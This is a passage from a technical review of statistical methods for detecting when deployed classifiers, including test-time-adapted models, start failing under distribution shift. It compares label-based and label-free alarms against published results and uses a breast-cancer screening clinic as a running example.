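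For the screening clinic, a reasonable compromise is to require proof of safety at launch and after any known major change, such as a new scanner, and to use the harm test in between. Until the model is proven safe, it can run silently while human readers make the decisions.

### Betting against the limit

Timans and colleagues speed up the harm test by treating it as a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the risk is above the limit $\epsilon$. After each loss $z_i$, it multiplies its wealth by a factor that depends on the bet $\lambda_i$, so after $t$ losses it has

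$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\bigr).$$

The monitor must set each bet before it receives the next label. If the risk never exceeds the limit, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. To keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, the monitor therefore raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20.

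With a limit of 15% and a constant bet of 2, each mistake multiplies wealth by 2.7 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7. At a true error rate of 15%, the expected factor is $0.15\times2.7+0.85\times0.7=1$. At an error rate of 50%, wealth grows by about 37% per label on average, and the alarm goes off after about ten labels.

A constant bet is very slow to detect failure if the model has done well for a long time. Over 1,000 steps with a 10% error rate, wealth would fall so low that returning to 1 would take about 700 labels at the 50% error rate. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the bet to recent losses and bet nothing when the recent average loss is below the limit.

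This test concerns the risk at each step, not the average since launch. It does not need independent cases, but it does need a true label for every case it uses. The researchers tried it on an outlier detector that had to separate photographs of objects from photographs of house numbers. The share of house numbers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The limit on the error rate and the allowance for false alarms were both 10%. They repeated the experiment 50 times for many detector thresholds and compared the betting test with two other methods. One was a plain average, which raises an alarm as soon as the observed error passes 10%. The other was an earlier test based on the same kind of statistical bound as some confidence sequences.

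| Labels per step | Steps kept in the window | Delay, plain average | Thresholds with too many false alarms, plain average | Delay, betting | Delay, earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 807 steps |
| 1 | 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 | 831 |
| 1 | 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 833 |
| 10 | 50 | 68 | 4% | 176 | 695 |

The betting test and the earlier test raised no false alarms in any of these settings, and the betting test took less than half as long to raise a correct one. The plain average with a window of 50 was much faster than both, but it exceeded the false-alarm allowance at most thresholds. Giving the betting test ten labels per step halved its delay in steps but used about five times as many labels.

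The guarantee applies to each detector threshold separately. An operator who runs many thresholds in parallel and keeps switching to the one that looks best loses the guarantee.

### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

A clinic with few true labels may still have cheap substitutes, such as the answers of a larger model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small labelled sample to correct the errors of such substitutes. In its simplest form, their estimate of the risk is

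$$\text{error against predicted labels, on unlabelled cases} + (\text{true error} - \text{error against predicted labels, on labelled cases}).$$

Suppose the classifier disagrees with the larger model's predicted labels on 8% of 1,500 unlabelled images. On 100 labelled images, it disagrees with the predicted labels on 9% and with the true diagnosis on 12%. The estimated error rate is $8 + (12 - 9) = 11\%$. The 3-point correction removes systematic bias, however poor the predicted labels are, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Good predicted labels make the estimate less variable. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the two rates based on predicted labels (here 8% and 9%) by a weight that the monitor learns from earlier data, so that poor predicted labels affect the estimate less.

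The estimates then replace the plain averages in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule. In both experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. One experiment monitored an image classifier as noise gradually increased, and the other monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200.

| Task | Running risk passes the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
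|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The predicted labels shortened the delay by a fifth in the image task and by about an eighth in the other. These gains were useful but modest, and both delays remained long. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, at step 450 with the strongest compared with step 509 with the weakest. The overall allowance for false alarms was 25% by default, which is probably too high for a hospital, and a lower allowance would lengthen the delays. In the image task, a monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

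*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that offers this kind of monitoring for weekly batches and a fixed limit. Its guarantee is approximate because the method needs enough true labels in every batch for the average to follow a bell curve. A clinic with about two cancers a week could not meet this condition for missed cancers, though it might for needless recalls.

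### Using the images to decide when to buy labels

Unlabelled images can also show when labels are worth collecting. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, November 2026) uses unlabelled inputs only for this purpose. Its monitor requests many labels when a batch of inputs is unusual, and only those labels can raise an alarm. The inputs alone would not be enough, as Cao's data show. For a model trained to predict income in California, the average inputs from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from the Californian ones by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

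The theory separates the time spent waiting for the next label from the time spent gathering evidence. Let $b$ be the share of cases that the monitor may label during normal operation, $\tau$ the limit, and $r$ the risk after the change. The constant $A$ controls false alarms, whose probability within the first $m$ cases is at most $m/A$. Cao proves that any monitor that chooses its labels without looking at the inputs has a worst-case delay of at least roughly

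$$\frac{\ln A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}, \qquad h(r) = r\ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}.$$

The first term is the number of cases needed for enough evidence if the monitor labels every case. The second is the wait for the next label if the risk rises just after the previous one. With a limit of 15%, a new risk of 25% and $A$ equal to one million, the first term is about 410 cases. The second is 100 cases if the monitor labels 1% of them and 500 if it labels 0.2%. When a harmful change also clearly shifts the inputs, a monitor triggered by the inputs can avoid nearly all of this wait. Cao proves this for inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution and shift by a fixed amount. If the inputs stay the same, triggering on them cannot remove the wait.

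Cao tested the method on census data, using one model that predicted income and another that predicted travel time to work. Both models were trained on data from California, and each was tested on data from three places where it did worse. In another test, the inputs stayed the same and only the errors became more common. Each test had 500 runs, and a run counted as a miss if no alarm came within 200,000 cases.

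| Task and normal label share | Delay with input trigger | Best label-only delay | Missed with unchanged inputs: input trigger | Missed: label-only | Missed: both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 1,063–2,030 cases | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 153 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times | 458 | 0 | 4 |
| Travel time, 1% | 838–1,029 | 4.4–4.6 times | 411 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel time, 0.2% | 858–1,051 | 18–19 times | 500 | 2 | 49 |

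The input trigger was much faster when the inputs changed, but often useless when they did not, as with the clinic's new guideline on early lesions. Combining it with a label-only rule kept nearly all the speed and caught most of the other cases, though more slowly than the label-only rule alone. The differences in delay are far larger than the 100 or 500 cases the theory guarantees, so much of the gap may come from the particular label-only rules used in the comparison.

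The label budget covers only normal operation, so it leaves out the extra labels needed to detect failure quickly after a shift. A harmless shift can trigger the same intensive labelling as a harmful one. In Washington, where the income model had improved, the input trigger requested more than 99.7% of all labels. The clinic would need a separate cap on labelling after a shift, and it could not rely on the measured delays once it reached that cap. The method also assumes that each label arrives as soon as the monitor requests it.

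### Late and unrepresentative labels

If labels arrive six weeks late, every alarm comes at least six weeks late, and an adapted model may have changed again by then. The clinic should therefore store each prediction when the model makes it and compare the label with that stored prediction. Running the current version on old images would test a different model from the one that made the original predictions.

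Delays that depend on the diagnosis cause a more serious problem. Suppose the model recalls 40 of 1,000 women, and biopsy results arrive within weeks showing that eight of the 40 have cancer and 32 were recalled needlessly. A monitor that used labels as they came in would calculate an error rate of 80%. If cancer appeared in four of the other 960 women during the next three years, the true error rate would be 36 in 1,000, or 3.6%.

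The clinic can avoid this bias by grouping women by the month they were screened and adding each group to the monitor only when its follow-up is complete. For missed cancers, this takes about three years. The clinic can monitor the rate of needless recalls within weeks, provided it divides by all women screened and not only by those with results. To check for missed cancers sooner, it could ask experts to reread a random sample of images that the model cleared. Their opinion is an imperfect label, since some cancers are not visible yet.

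The way staff choose cases for review can also make the labels unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of images are difficult, and the model errs on 30% of those and 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 7.5%. If half of the reviewed images are difficult, the error rate among them all is 17.5%, which would breach a 15% limit. Lamaakal and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires cases to be sampled uniformly at random from the recent window, or from fixed groups within it.

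An operator can review a larger share of difficult images than of other images by sampling each group at a known rate and weighting the results. In this example, each difficult image would count 0.2 and each other image 1.8, which restores the estimate of 7.5%. Weighting works only if every case has some chance of getting a label. Women whom neither the model nor a radiologist recalls have no chance of a prompt biopsy, so weighting biopsy results cannot show how many cancers both have missed.

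## Detecting failure without labels

Until the labels for missed cancers arrive, the clinic has only the images and the model's outputs. The same images can occur with different error rates, so any method that works without labels has to rely on an assumption instead. Some methods estimate the model's accuracy. Others raise an alarm when accuracy seems to have fallen too far, and they limit the probability of a false alarm as long as their assumption holds.

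Adaptation makes failure harder to detect without labels. Label-free methods mostly rely on the model's confidence or the stability of its predictions, and adaptation can change both without improving the model.

### Accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which is the average probability it gives to its predicted class. If that average is 0.93, the estimated accuracy is 93%. This works if predicted probabilities match actual frequencies on the new data, which the operator cannot check without labels.

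Garg and colleagues' estimator instead uses a confidence threshold, set on labelled source data so that the share of predictions below it equals the model's error rate on that data. If the model is wrong on 8% of source images, the threshold is set at the confidence that 8% of its predictions fall below, say 0.6. If 20% of its predictions on new images then fall below 0.6, the estimated error rate is 20%. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, but the share below the threshold must still match the error rate after the shift.

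Entropy minimisation can break that match because it raises confidence directly. If Tent left only 5% of the new predictions below 0.6, the estimated error rate would fall from 20% to 5%, even if the model made all the same mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that a threshold set before adaptation is not enough, because many adaptation methods change the scale of a model's uncertainty.

### Agreement between dropout passes

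Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, designed an accuracy estimate for models that are adapting. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network's internal outputs. For each batch:

1. The adapted model predicts as usual.
2. It predicts the same batch ten more times with dropout, each time with different parts switched off.
3. The share of dropout predictions that differ from the usual ones is a first estimate of the error rate.
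4. A correction raises this estimate if the predictions are concentrated in a few classes.

Disagreement between models can measure their error. Suppose that 80% of many independently trained models would label an image a cat and 20% a dog. Two models picked at random disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. If 80% of images with this split are cats and the rest are dogs, a model picked at random is wrong with probability $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$. The two rates are equal, so the operator can estimate the error rate without labels by measuring how often the models disagree.

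This argument assumes that dropout passes behave like independently trained models and that the split of their votes matches the true frequencies. The second assumption fails when a model collapses, because all the passes can then predict the same wrong class, which makes the estimated error rate zero.

The correction is for this case. With $C$ classes, the final estimate is

$$\text{error} \approx \left(\frac{H_{\text{avg}}}{\ln C}\right)^{-3}\times\text{disagreement},$$

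where $H_{\text{avg}}$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities averaged over the batch and the dropout passes. If the predictions are spread evenly over all ten classes of a problem, the factor is 1. If they are spread over only five, it is about 2.9, so 10% disagreement becomes an estimated error rate of 29%. Lee and colleagues' theory also contains a second term, which they leave out because there is too little information to calculate it.

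The estimate was tested with six adaptation methods, including SoTTA, which learns from confident images and balances the classes among them. The table shows results for streams in which the model was adapted to 15 kinds of image damage in turn without being reset. CIFAR-100-C is a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes. Each number is the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracy of a batch. The "source check" is the adapted model's accuracy on labelled source images.

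| Method | Average confidence, CIFAR-100-C | Source check, CIFAR-100-C | AETTA, CIFAR-100-C | AETTA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 58.3 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| EATA | 76.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| SAR | 24.1 | 38.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| CoTTA | 36.3 | 46.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| RoTTA | 27.2 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| SoTTA | 21.9 | 17.2 | 5.3 | 19.2 |

Average confidence was least reliable when adaptation failed, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Tent and EATA both failed on CIFAR-100-C, but their confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. The source check worked well for EATA because EATA's failure also ruined its predictions on source images. For methods that didn't fail, the check overestimated accuracy because source images were easier than damaged ones.

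The models being compared have to differ, or they make the same mistakes. When Lee and colleagues measured agreement between the current model and the version just before its latest update, which are nearly identical, the estimate was off by 80.9 points for Tent and 94.0 for EATA.

AETTA was far better on the failing models, and some of its error is due to chance. A batch contains only 64 images, so if the true accuracy is 70%, a single batch's accuracy differs from it by about 4.6 points on average. Chance cannot explain the gaps of 19.2 points for SoTTA on ImageNet-C and 20.2 points for EATA when it adapted to one kind of damage at a time on CIFAR-100-C.

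The correction assumes that a healthy model spreads its predictions evenly across classes. A batch of 64 cannot cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-C, so if every prediction were fully confident, the correction factor would be at least 4.6 even if the model had not collapsed. This may contribute to the larger errors on ImageNet-C. The assumption is clearly wrong for the screening clinic. If the average score is 0.04, the factor is about 70, which would turn 1% disagreement into an estimated error rate of 70%. The clinic would have to compare the predictions with a realistic share of cancers instead, and a change in that share would then look like a change in accuracy.

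### Disagreement between plausible models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do not estimate accuracy. Their method, D3M, tests whether other models that fit the training data about equally well disagree with the deployed one unusually often:

1. **Train.** The developers give the network a last layer that produces a probability distribution over its outputs, instead of a single set of outputs. Sampling from this distribution gives many plausible alternative predictions. The average prediction is the one the operator uses.
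2. **Calibrate.** They draw a small random set of held-out source inputs and sample many alternative predictions for it. They record the highest rate at which any alternative disagrees with the average prediction. Repeating this many times shows which maximum rates are normal.
3. **Deploy.** The operator does the same with a set of new inputs of the same size. If the maximum disagreement is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values, D3M raises an alarm.

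The operator needs to store only the recorded values and the model, not the training data. D3M assumes that harmful shifts increase disagreement among the plausible models and harmless ones mostly don't. It would miss a shift where all of these models make the same mistake, as they would under the clinic's new guideline on early lesions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where performance was known to fall: data on heart disease at different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of tests in which each method detected the decline, with the chance of a false alarm set at 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training during deployment.

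| Data | New inputs | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40% | 37% |
| | 20 | 45% | 54% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

D3M did well on the tissue slides, but its results on heart disease varied widely. With 50 inputs, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs, so an operator with one trained model could have a good monitor or a poor one. Nguyen and colleagues also report that D3M needs careful tuning.

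One test of D3M used a model that predicts from hospital records whether patients in general internal medicine will die within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and monitored on each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms. In a second test, the model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and monitored on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the decline about as well as the strongest alternatives. Neither test shows whether D3M would detect a decline that develops naturally in a hospital, because the first had almost no decline and the second used an artificial mixture of patients that every method flagged.

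The 10% false-alarm rate applies to a single check, so weekly checks would produce about five false alarms a year even if the data never changed.

All of these models had fixed parameters. If the clinic adapted the model, the disagreement rates recorded before deployment would describe an older version. The clinic could use unlabelled source images to record new rates after each update. But if adaptation had made all the plausible models confident in the same wrong answers, disagreement could still look normal.

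### Training a second model to find the errors

An alarm can use a confidence sequence to remain valid under repeated checks, as the supervised rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas does. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts that rule to unlabelled data by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. The second model's predictions need not be accurate, as long as they are usually higher for larger errors.

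The operator uses labelled source data to choose two thresholds, one separating high true errors from low ones and the other separating high predicted errors from low ones. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs with a high predicted error and subtracts the share of source inputs that were false flags, which had a high predicted error but a low true error. The probability of a false alarm stays within the chosen limit if false flags are no more common in the stream, on average since deployment, than in the source data.

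In tests on four tabular datasets, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. It still usually identified between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and false flags rarely exceeded a quarter of all flags. In a larger test on census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained an income model for each state and applied it to the other states and to later years. Their alarm detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The supervised rule detected 1% of harmful shifts when they simply replaced true errors with predicted ones. None of the models in these experiments was adapting.

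### An alarm for models that keep changing

Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to adapted models. Let $p_0$ be the source model and $p_k$ the version in use at step $k$. Their alarm tests the hypothesis that the running risk has never exceeded the source risk by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}R_k(p_k)\le R_0(p_0)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }t\ge1.$$

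They replace the unknown loss with a loss proxy, a quantity that the operator can calculate without labels and that tends to be high when the model is wrong. Their main proxy is the model's uncertainty,

$$u = 1-\max_c p(x)_c.$$

For predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.3. If the probabilities were accurate, this would be the chance that the prediction is wrong. The alarm can work even if they are inaccurate, as long as uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones reasonably well.

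The monitor flags an input if its uncertainty is above a threshold $\lambda_k$. Write $z_k$ for the true loss and call a loss high if it is above a second threshold, $\tau$. Assumption 1 is then

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}P_k(u_k>\lambda_k,\,z_k\le\tau)\;\le\;P_0(u_0>\lambda_0,\,z_0\le\tau)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}P_k(u_k\le\lambda_k,\,z_k>\tau).$$

The left side is the average share of false flags in the stream. The right side is the share of false flags on source data plus the average share of high losses the monitor missed. False flags can therefore become more common than on source data, as long as the increase is no larger than the average share of missed high losses. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption leaves out the missed high losses, so it is harder to satisfy.

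For right-or-wrong predictions, the rest is simple counting:

$$\text{error rate}=\text{flagged}-\text{false flags}+\text{missed errors}.$$

The operator can count the flags in the stream but cannot tell which are false or how many errors are missing. Assumption 1 limits how far false flags can exceed missed errors, so the error rate must be at least the flagged share minus the source share of false flags. Proposition 1 states this for any loss between zero and a fixed maximum:

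$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}R_k(p_k)\ge\tau\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}P_k(u_k>\lambda_k)-P_0(u_0>\lambda_0,\,z_0\le\tau)\right).$$

The factor $\tau$ appears because a loss above $\tau$ contributes at least $\tau$ to the average. With the 0–1 loss, any threshold between 0 and 1 separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, so the operator can set $\tau$ arbitrarily close to 1, and the factor drops out.

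### When wrong answers become confident

Suppose the monitor flags 4% of source inputs even though the model is right about them, and it flags 45% of inputs in deployment. Under Assumption 1, the deployment error rate is at least about $45-4=41\%$.

Now suppose adaptation makes the model confident in many of its wrong answers, and the flagged share falls to 15%. The bound drops to 11%, although the model may be making just as many mistakes. The first two columns of the table show possible numbers for these cases. The third shows a harmless shift that makes the model less confident in its right answers. The limit is 15%, and the table leaves out the margins for chance.

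| Per 100 inputs | Wrong and uncertain | Wrong and confident | Right but uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 40 | 13 | 5 |
| Flagged but right | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Wrong but not flagged | 6 | 33 | 3 |
| True error rate | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Lower bound | 41% | 11% | 26% |
| Assumption 1 | Holds: 5 ≤ 4 + 6 | Holds: 2 ≤ 4 + 33 | Fails: 25 > 4 + 3 |
| Alarm | Correct | None, although needed | False |

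Assumption 1 holds by the widest margin in the middle column, where the alarm is useless. Confident mistakes count as missed errors, which make the inequality easier to satisfy. The assumption therefore protects against false alarms, but an operator who has confirmed it still doesn't know whether the alarm would detect a failure.

### Setting a new threshold after each update

Schirmer and colleagues reduce this problem by changing the flagging threshold along with the model. Before deployment, they choose $\lambda_0$ and $\tau$ on a labelled calibration set by maximising the F1 score,

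$$F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}},$$

where TP counts flagged high losses, FP false flags and FN missed high losses. After each update, they run the adapted model on the same calibration set and choose a new $\lambda_k$ in the same way, keeping $\tau$ fixed. If Tent has lowered the uncertainty of typical mistakes from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold can move down with it.

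The calibration images come from the source distribution. If adaptation has made the clinic's model confidently wrong on images from scanner B but has hardly changed its behaviour on those from scanner A, the new threshold will not correct for this.

The method also requires labelled source data throughout deployment, which the supplier of a purchased model may not provide. With 1,000 calibration images and batches of 32, the model makes about 31 extra predictions for every real one. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, reducing the calibration set to 100 images made little difference, apart from a slight delay when noise increased gradually. Recalibrating less often would also save computing time, but they leave this for future work.

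The rest of the alarm rule is the same as with labels, except that the lower confidence sequence is computed for this bound. The total allowance for false alarms was 0.2, with 0.175 for the stream and 0.025 for the source risk.

For the Brier score, multiplying by $\tau$ can make the bound too low to be useful. If $\tau$ were 0.3, the bound of 41% in the example would fall to about 12%. In this case, Schirmer and colleagues test whether high losses are more common than on the source data, instead of testing the average loss. This detects failures sooner, but the result is harder to interpret because what counts as a high loss depends on the calibration procedure.

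### How well the alarm worked

The main experiments used Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on three datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points on the error rate. In Yearbook, the model sorts American school portraits into two genders, and in FMoW-Time, it sorts satellite images by land use.

| Stream | What the model was facing | Running risk | Label-free alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Undamaged photographs | Within the limit | Silent |
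| ImageNet-C | Severe noise from the start | Above the limit | Within 25 steps |
| Yearbook | Portraits from 1970–2013, after training on 1930–1969 | Above the limit | Raised |
| FMoW-Time | Images from 2015–2017, after training on 2002–2014 | Rising but within the limit | Silent |

The results were the same for all four adaptation methods. On the noisy photographs, 25 steps equal 800 images, but such severe noise is an easy case because the error rate is far above the limit from the start.

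Adaptation kept the risk within the limit for the whole FMoW-Time stream, so these results do not show that every adapted model must eventually fail. The abstract of Schirmer and colleagues' paper has two versions, which differ on this point. The preprint calls adaptation "only a temporary solution", whereas the conference version says that "there are scenarios where, despite adaptation", performance drops enough to justify retraining. The experiments support the second, more cautious statement.

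In a separate test, Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise to measure how much the lack of labels impairs detection. Tent delayed the risk passing the limit but did not prevent it. The supervised alarm went off first, and the label-free alarm followed closely. If Assumption 1 holds, the label-free alarm cannot come first, because its lower bound is never above the supervised alarm's. The label-free alarm therefore shares any delay caused by averaging since launch. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm.

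Substituting uncertainty directly for the loss in the supervised rule worked much worse. In the gradual-noise test, this version detected the violation in only one of four cases. It missed the decline on Yearbook with every adaptation method and raised a false alarm on undamaged photographs with CoTTA.

Amoukou and colleagues' bound also performed poorly on adapted models. It raised a false alarm with CoTTA and missed the severe noise for three of the five models tested, including the frozen source model. Its assumption failed in nearly every setting. However, Schirmer and colleagues again used uncertainty as the proxy instead of a second model trained to predict errors, so they did not test the original method in full.

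### Collapse and a misleading proxy

In a test by Schirmer and colleagues, a monitor that relies on a model's own uncertainty detected the model's collapse, which it might have been expected to miss. They ran Tent on slightly noisy photographs with a learning rate of 0.1, which is far too high, and set the tolerance at 20 points so that the noise alone would not trigger an alarm. After a few updates, the model gave every image the same class, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards.

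The calibration set probably explains this success. A model that gives every image the same class is also wrong on nearly all the labelled source images. F1 is then highest when the monitor flags almost everything, so the flagged share of the stream rises even if the model is very confident. Lee and colleagues' source check worked on EATA for the same reason. But if a model failed only on the new images, the calibration set would not show the failure, and this experiment did not test that case.

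Uncertainty was a poor proxy for error in methods that change only the last layer. Schirmer and colleagues tested two such methods, T3A and STAD, which tracks how each class's features move over time. Both rescale the class prototypes at every step, which at first gives all images nearly the same uncertainty. As a result, the monitor could not separate right from wrong predictions, and the alarm failed under severe noise.

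The replacement proxy is the distance between an image's features $f(x)$ and the nearest class prototype $w_c$:

$$u=\min_c\lVert f(x)-w_c\rVert^2.$$

Rescaling affects this distance less, and the distance gave tighter bounds for both methods. The energy score, another common measure, is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. With the other adaptation methods, its bounds were valid but looser than those from uncertainty, perhaps because the model can still be right about an unfamiliar image.

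### Checking the assumption takes labels

An operator cannot choose between proxies or confirm Assumption 1 from the stream alone, because both require knowing which flags are false and which errors the monitor missed. Schirmer and colleagues could check the assumption because their benchmarks have labels. For adapted models, it held in most time steps, with slight violations early in some streams. The margin for chance is widest early on, so it may have prevented false alarms there. But the limit of 0.2 on the probability of a false alarm is guaranteed only if the assumption holds, and benchmark results cannot guarantee that it will hold for scanner B.

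The assumption failed throughout the severe-noise stream for the frozen source model. The method sets a new threshold only when the model changes, so a frozen model keeps its old threshold as the data shift. The lower bound was too high in that test and too low in Zhang and colleagues' image experiment, where Schirmer and colleagues' label-free alarm did not go off when applied to a frozen classifier. An operator who keeps a frozen copy for comparison therefore can't assume that the same alarm will work on both models.

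Zhang and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind label-free monitors are hard to validate, so their own method uses some true labels. The clinic can also use true labels to detect needless recalls. It needs a label-free alarm more for missed cancers, but uncertainty is probably least useful for detecting those. A cancer that is not yet visible can look exactly like healthy tissue, so the model may clear the woman with high confidence, and the monitor would not flag her.

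## Checking whether the alarm can be trusted

A monitor for an adapting model usually measures something the model produces, such as its entropy or its errors. Adaptation can improve these measurements without improving the model, for example when Tent lowers entropy. Updates can also change the model's outputs when the data have not changed, which may set off a false alarm. If that alarm triggers a reset, the reset changes the model again, which also affects the next measurements.

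Several monitors come with a proof that false alarms are rare. The proofs assume that the monitored values follow a certain pattern, and an adapting model can break that pattern.

### Betting that the data have changed

The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means every order of the same cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution meet this assumption, but a thousand images from scanner A followed by a thousand from scanner B do not, because a random order would almost never sort them by scanner.

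Timans and colleagues' test bets that the risk is above a limit. A conformal test martingale plays a similar game against exchangeability. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, it combines a measure of how unusual each case is with a rule for placing bets:

1. The monitor gives each new case a score, such as the size of the prediction error or the distance to the most similar earlier image.
2. It ranks this score among the earlier ones. The p-value $p$ is roughly the share of scores that are at least as high. If the data are exchangeable, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and earlier ones do not help to predict the next.
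3. A bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 chooses a number $\epsilon$ between −2 and 2 before seeing the p-value, then multiplies the wealth by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$.

Evenly spread p-values average 0.5, so the factor averages 1. The wealth's expected next value therefore equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in Timans and colleagues' test, gives an alarm set at a wealth of 100 at most a 1% chance of ever going off while the data remain exchangeable. If unusual cases start to arrive and every p-value is 0.2, a bet of $\epsilon=-1$ multiplies the wealth by 1.3 with each case, and the wealth passes 100 after 18 cases.

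The alarm shows that the pattern has changed, but not that the model makes more mistakes. It can also miss a real change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that p-values can stay evenly spread when the data are no longer exchangeable, so the bettor has nothing to win.

### Matching entropy instead of minimising it

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, use the betting game both to detect a shift and to decide how far to adapt. Their method, POEM, needs unlabelled source images, from which it records how the source model's entropy is normally distributed. For each new image:

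1. It finds where the image's entropy falls among the source entropies, as a fraction $u$. An entropy higher than 80% of them gives $u=0.8$.
2. It bets on whether $u$ is above or below 0.5, with an $\epsilon$ learned from earlier images. If entropies have been running high, $\epsilon$ is positive.
3. It uses the same $\epsilon$ to set a target, $\tfrac12\epsilon u^2+(1-\tfrac12\epsilon)u$. With $\epsilon=1$ and $u=0.8$, the target is 0.72.
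4. A training step moves the image's entropy towards the source entropy at that position.

When the data has not shifted, $\epsilon$ stays near zero, the target equals the current entropy, and the model hardly changes. On undamaged photographs, POEM left a ResNet-50's calibration error at 2.4%, whereas Tent raised it to 8.9%.

At the highest severity level of ImageNet-C, processing one image at a time, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. With a ResNet-50, POEM reached 38.9% and EATA 38.6%. On four of the 15 types of corruption, POEM made the ResNet-50 less accurate than it was without adaptation. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 21.6% on snow and from 18.6% to 9.1% on elastic distortion.

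The wealth is a poor measure of how much a shift harms accuracy, because even a slight shift produces enormous wealth if the stream is long enough. Without adaptation, the wealth reached about $10^{200}$ on photographs with the mildest level of added brightness, although even the highest level only lowers the network's accuracy from 80% to 69%. With adaptation, the wealth levelled off. Bar and colleagues interpret this as successful adaptation, but it shows only that the entropies look like source entropies again.

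Entropy can also change when adaptation is unnecessary. If the clinic invites more women at higher risk, more images may get intermediate scores. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that such a label shift could trigger needless adaptation.

### Separating mild shifts from harmful ones

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces these alarms by running two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, scoring each by its distance from earlier ones. The other scores prediction errors, so it needs true labels.

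Once the input monitor detects a change, the error monitor reweights the old cases to match the new inputs, as in the earlier calculation for covariate shift. An error then counts as unusually large only if it is large for that kind of input. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age.

| Change among the patients | Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
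|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a group well represented in training | Detects a change | Quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Patients much older than those in training | Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children | Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

The diagnosis is less certain when several things change at once. If the clinic installed scanner B and adopted its new guideline in the same month, both monitors could go off, and someone using the table would wrongly diagnose covariate shift alone. Poorly estimated weights can also set off the error monitor.

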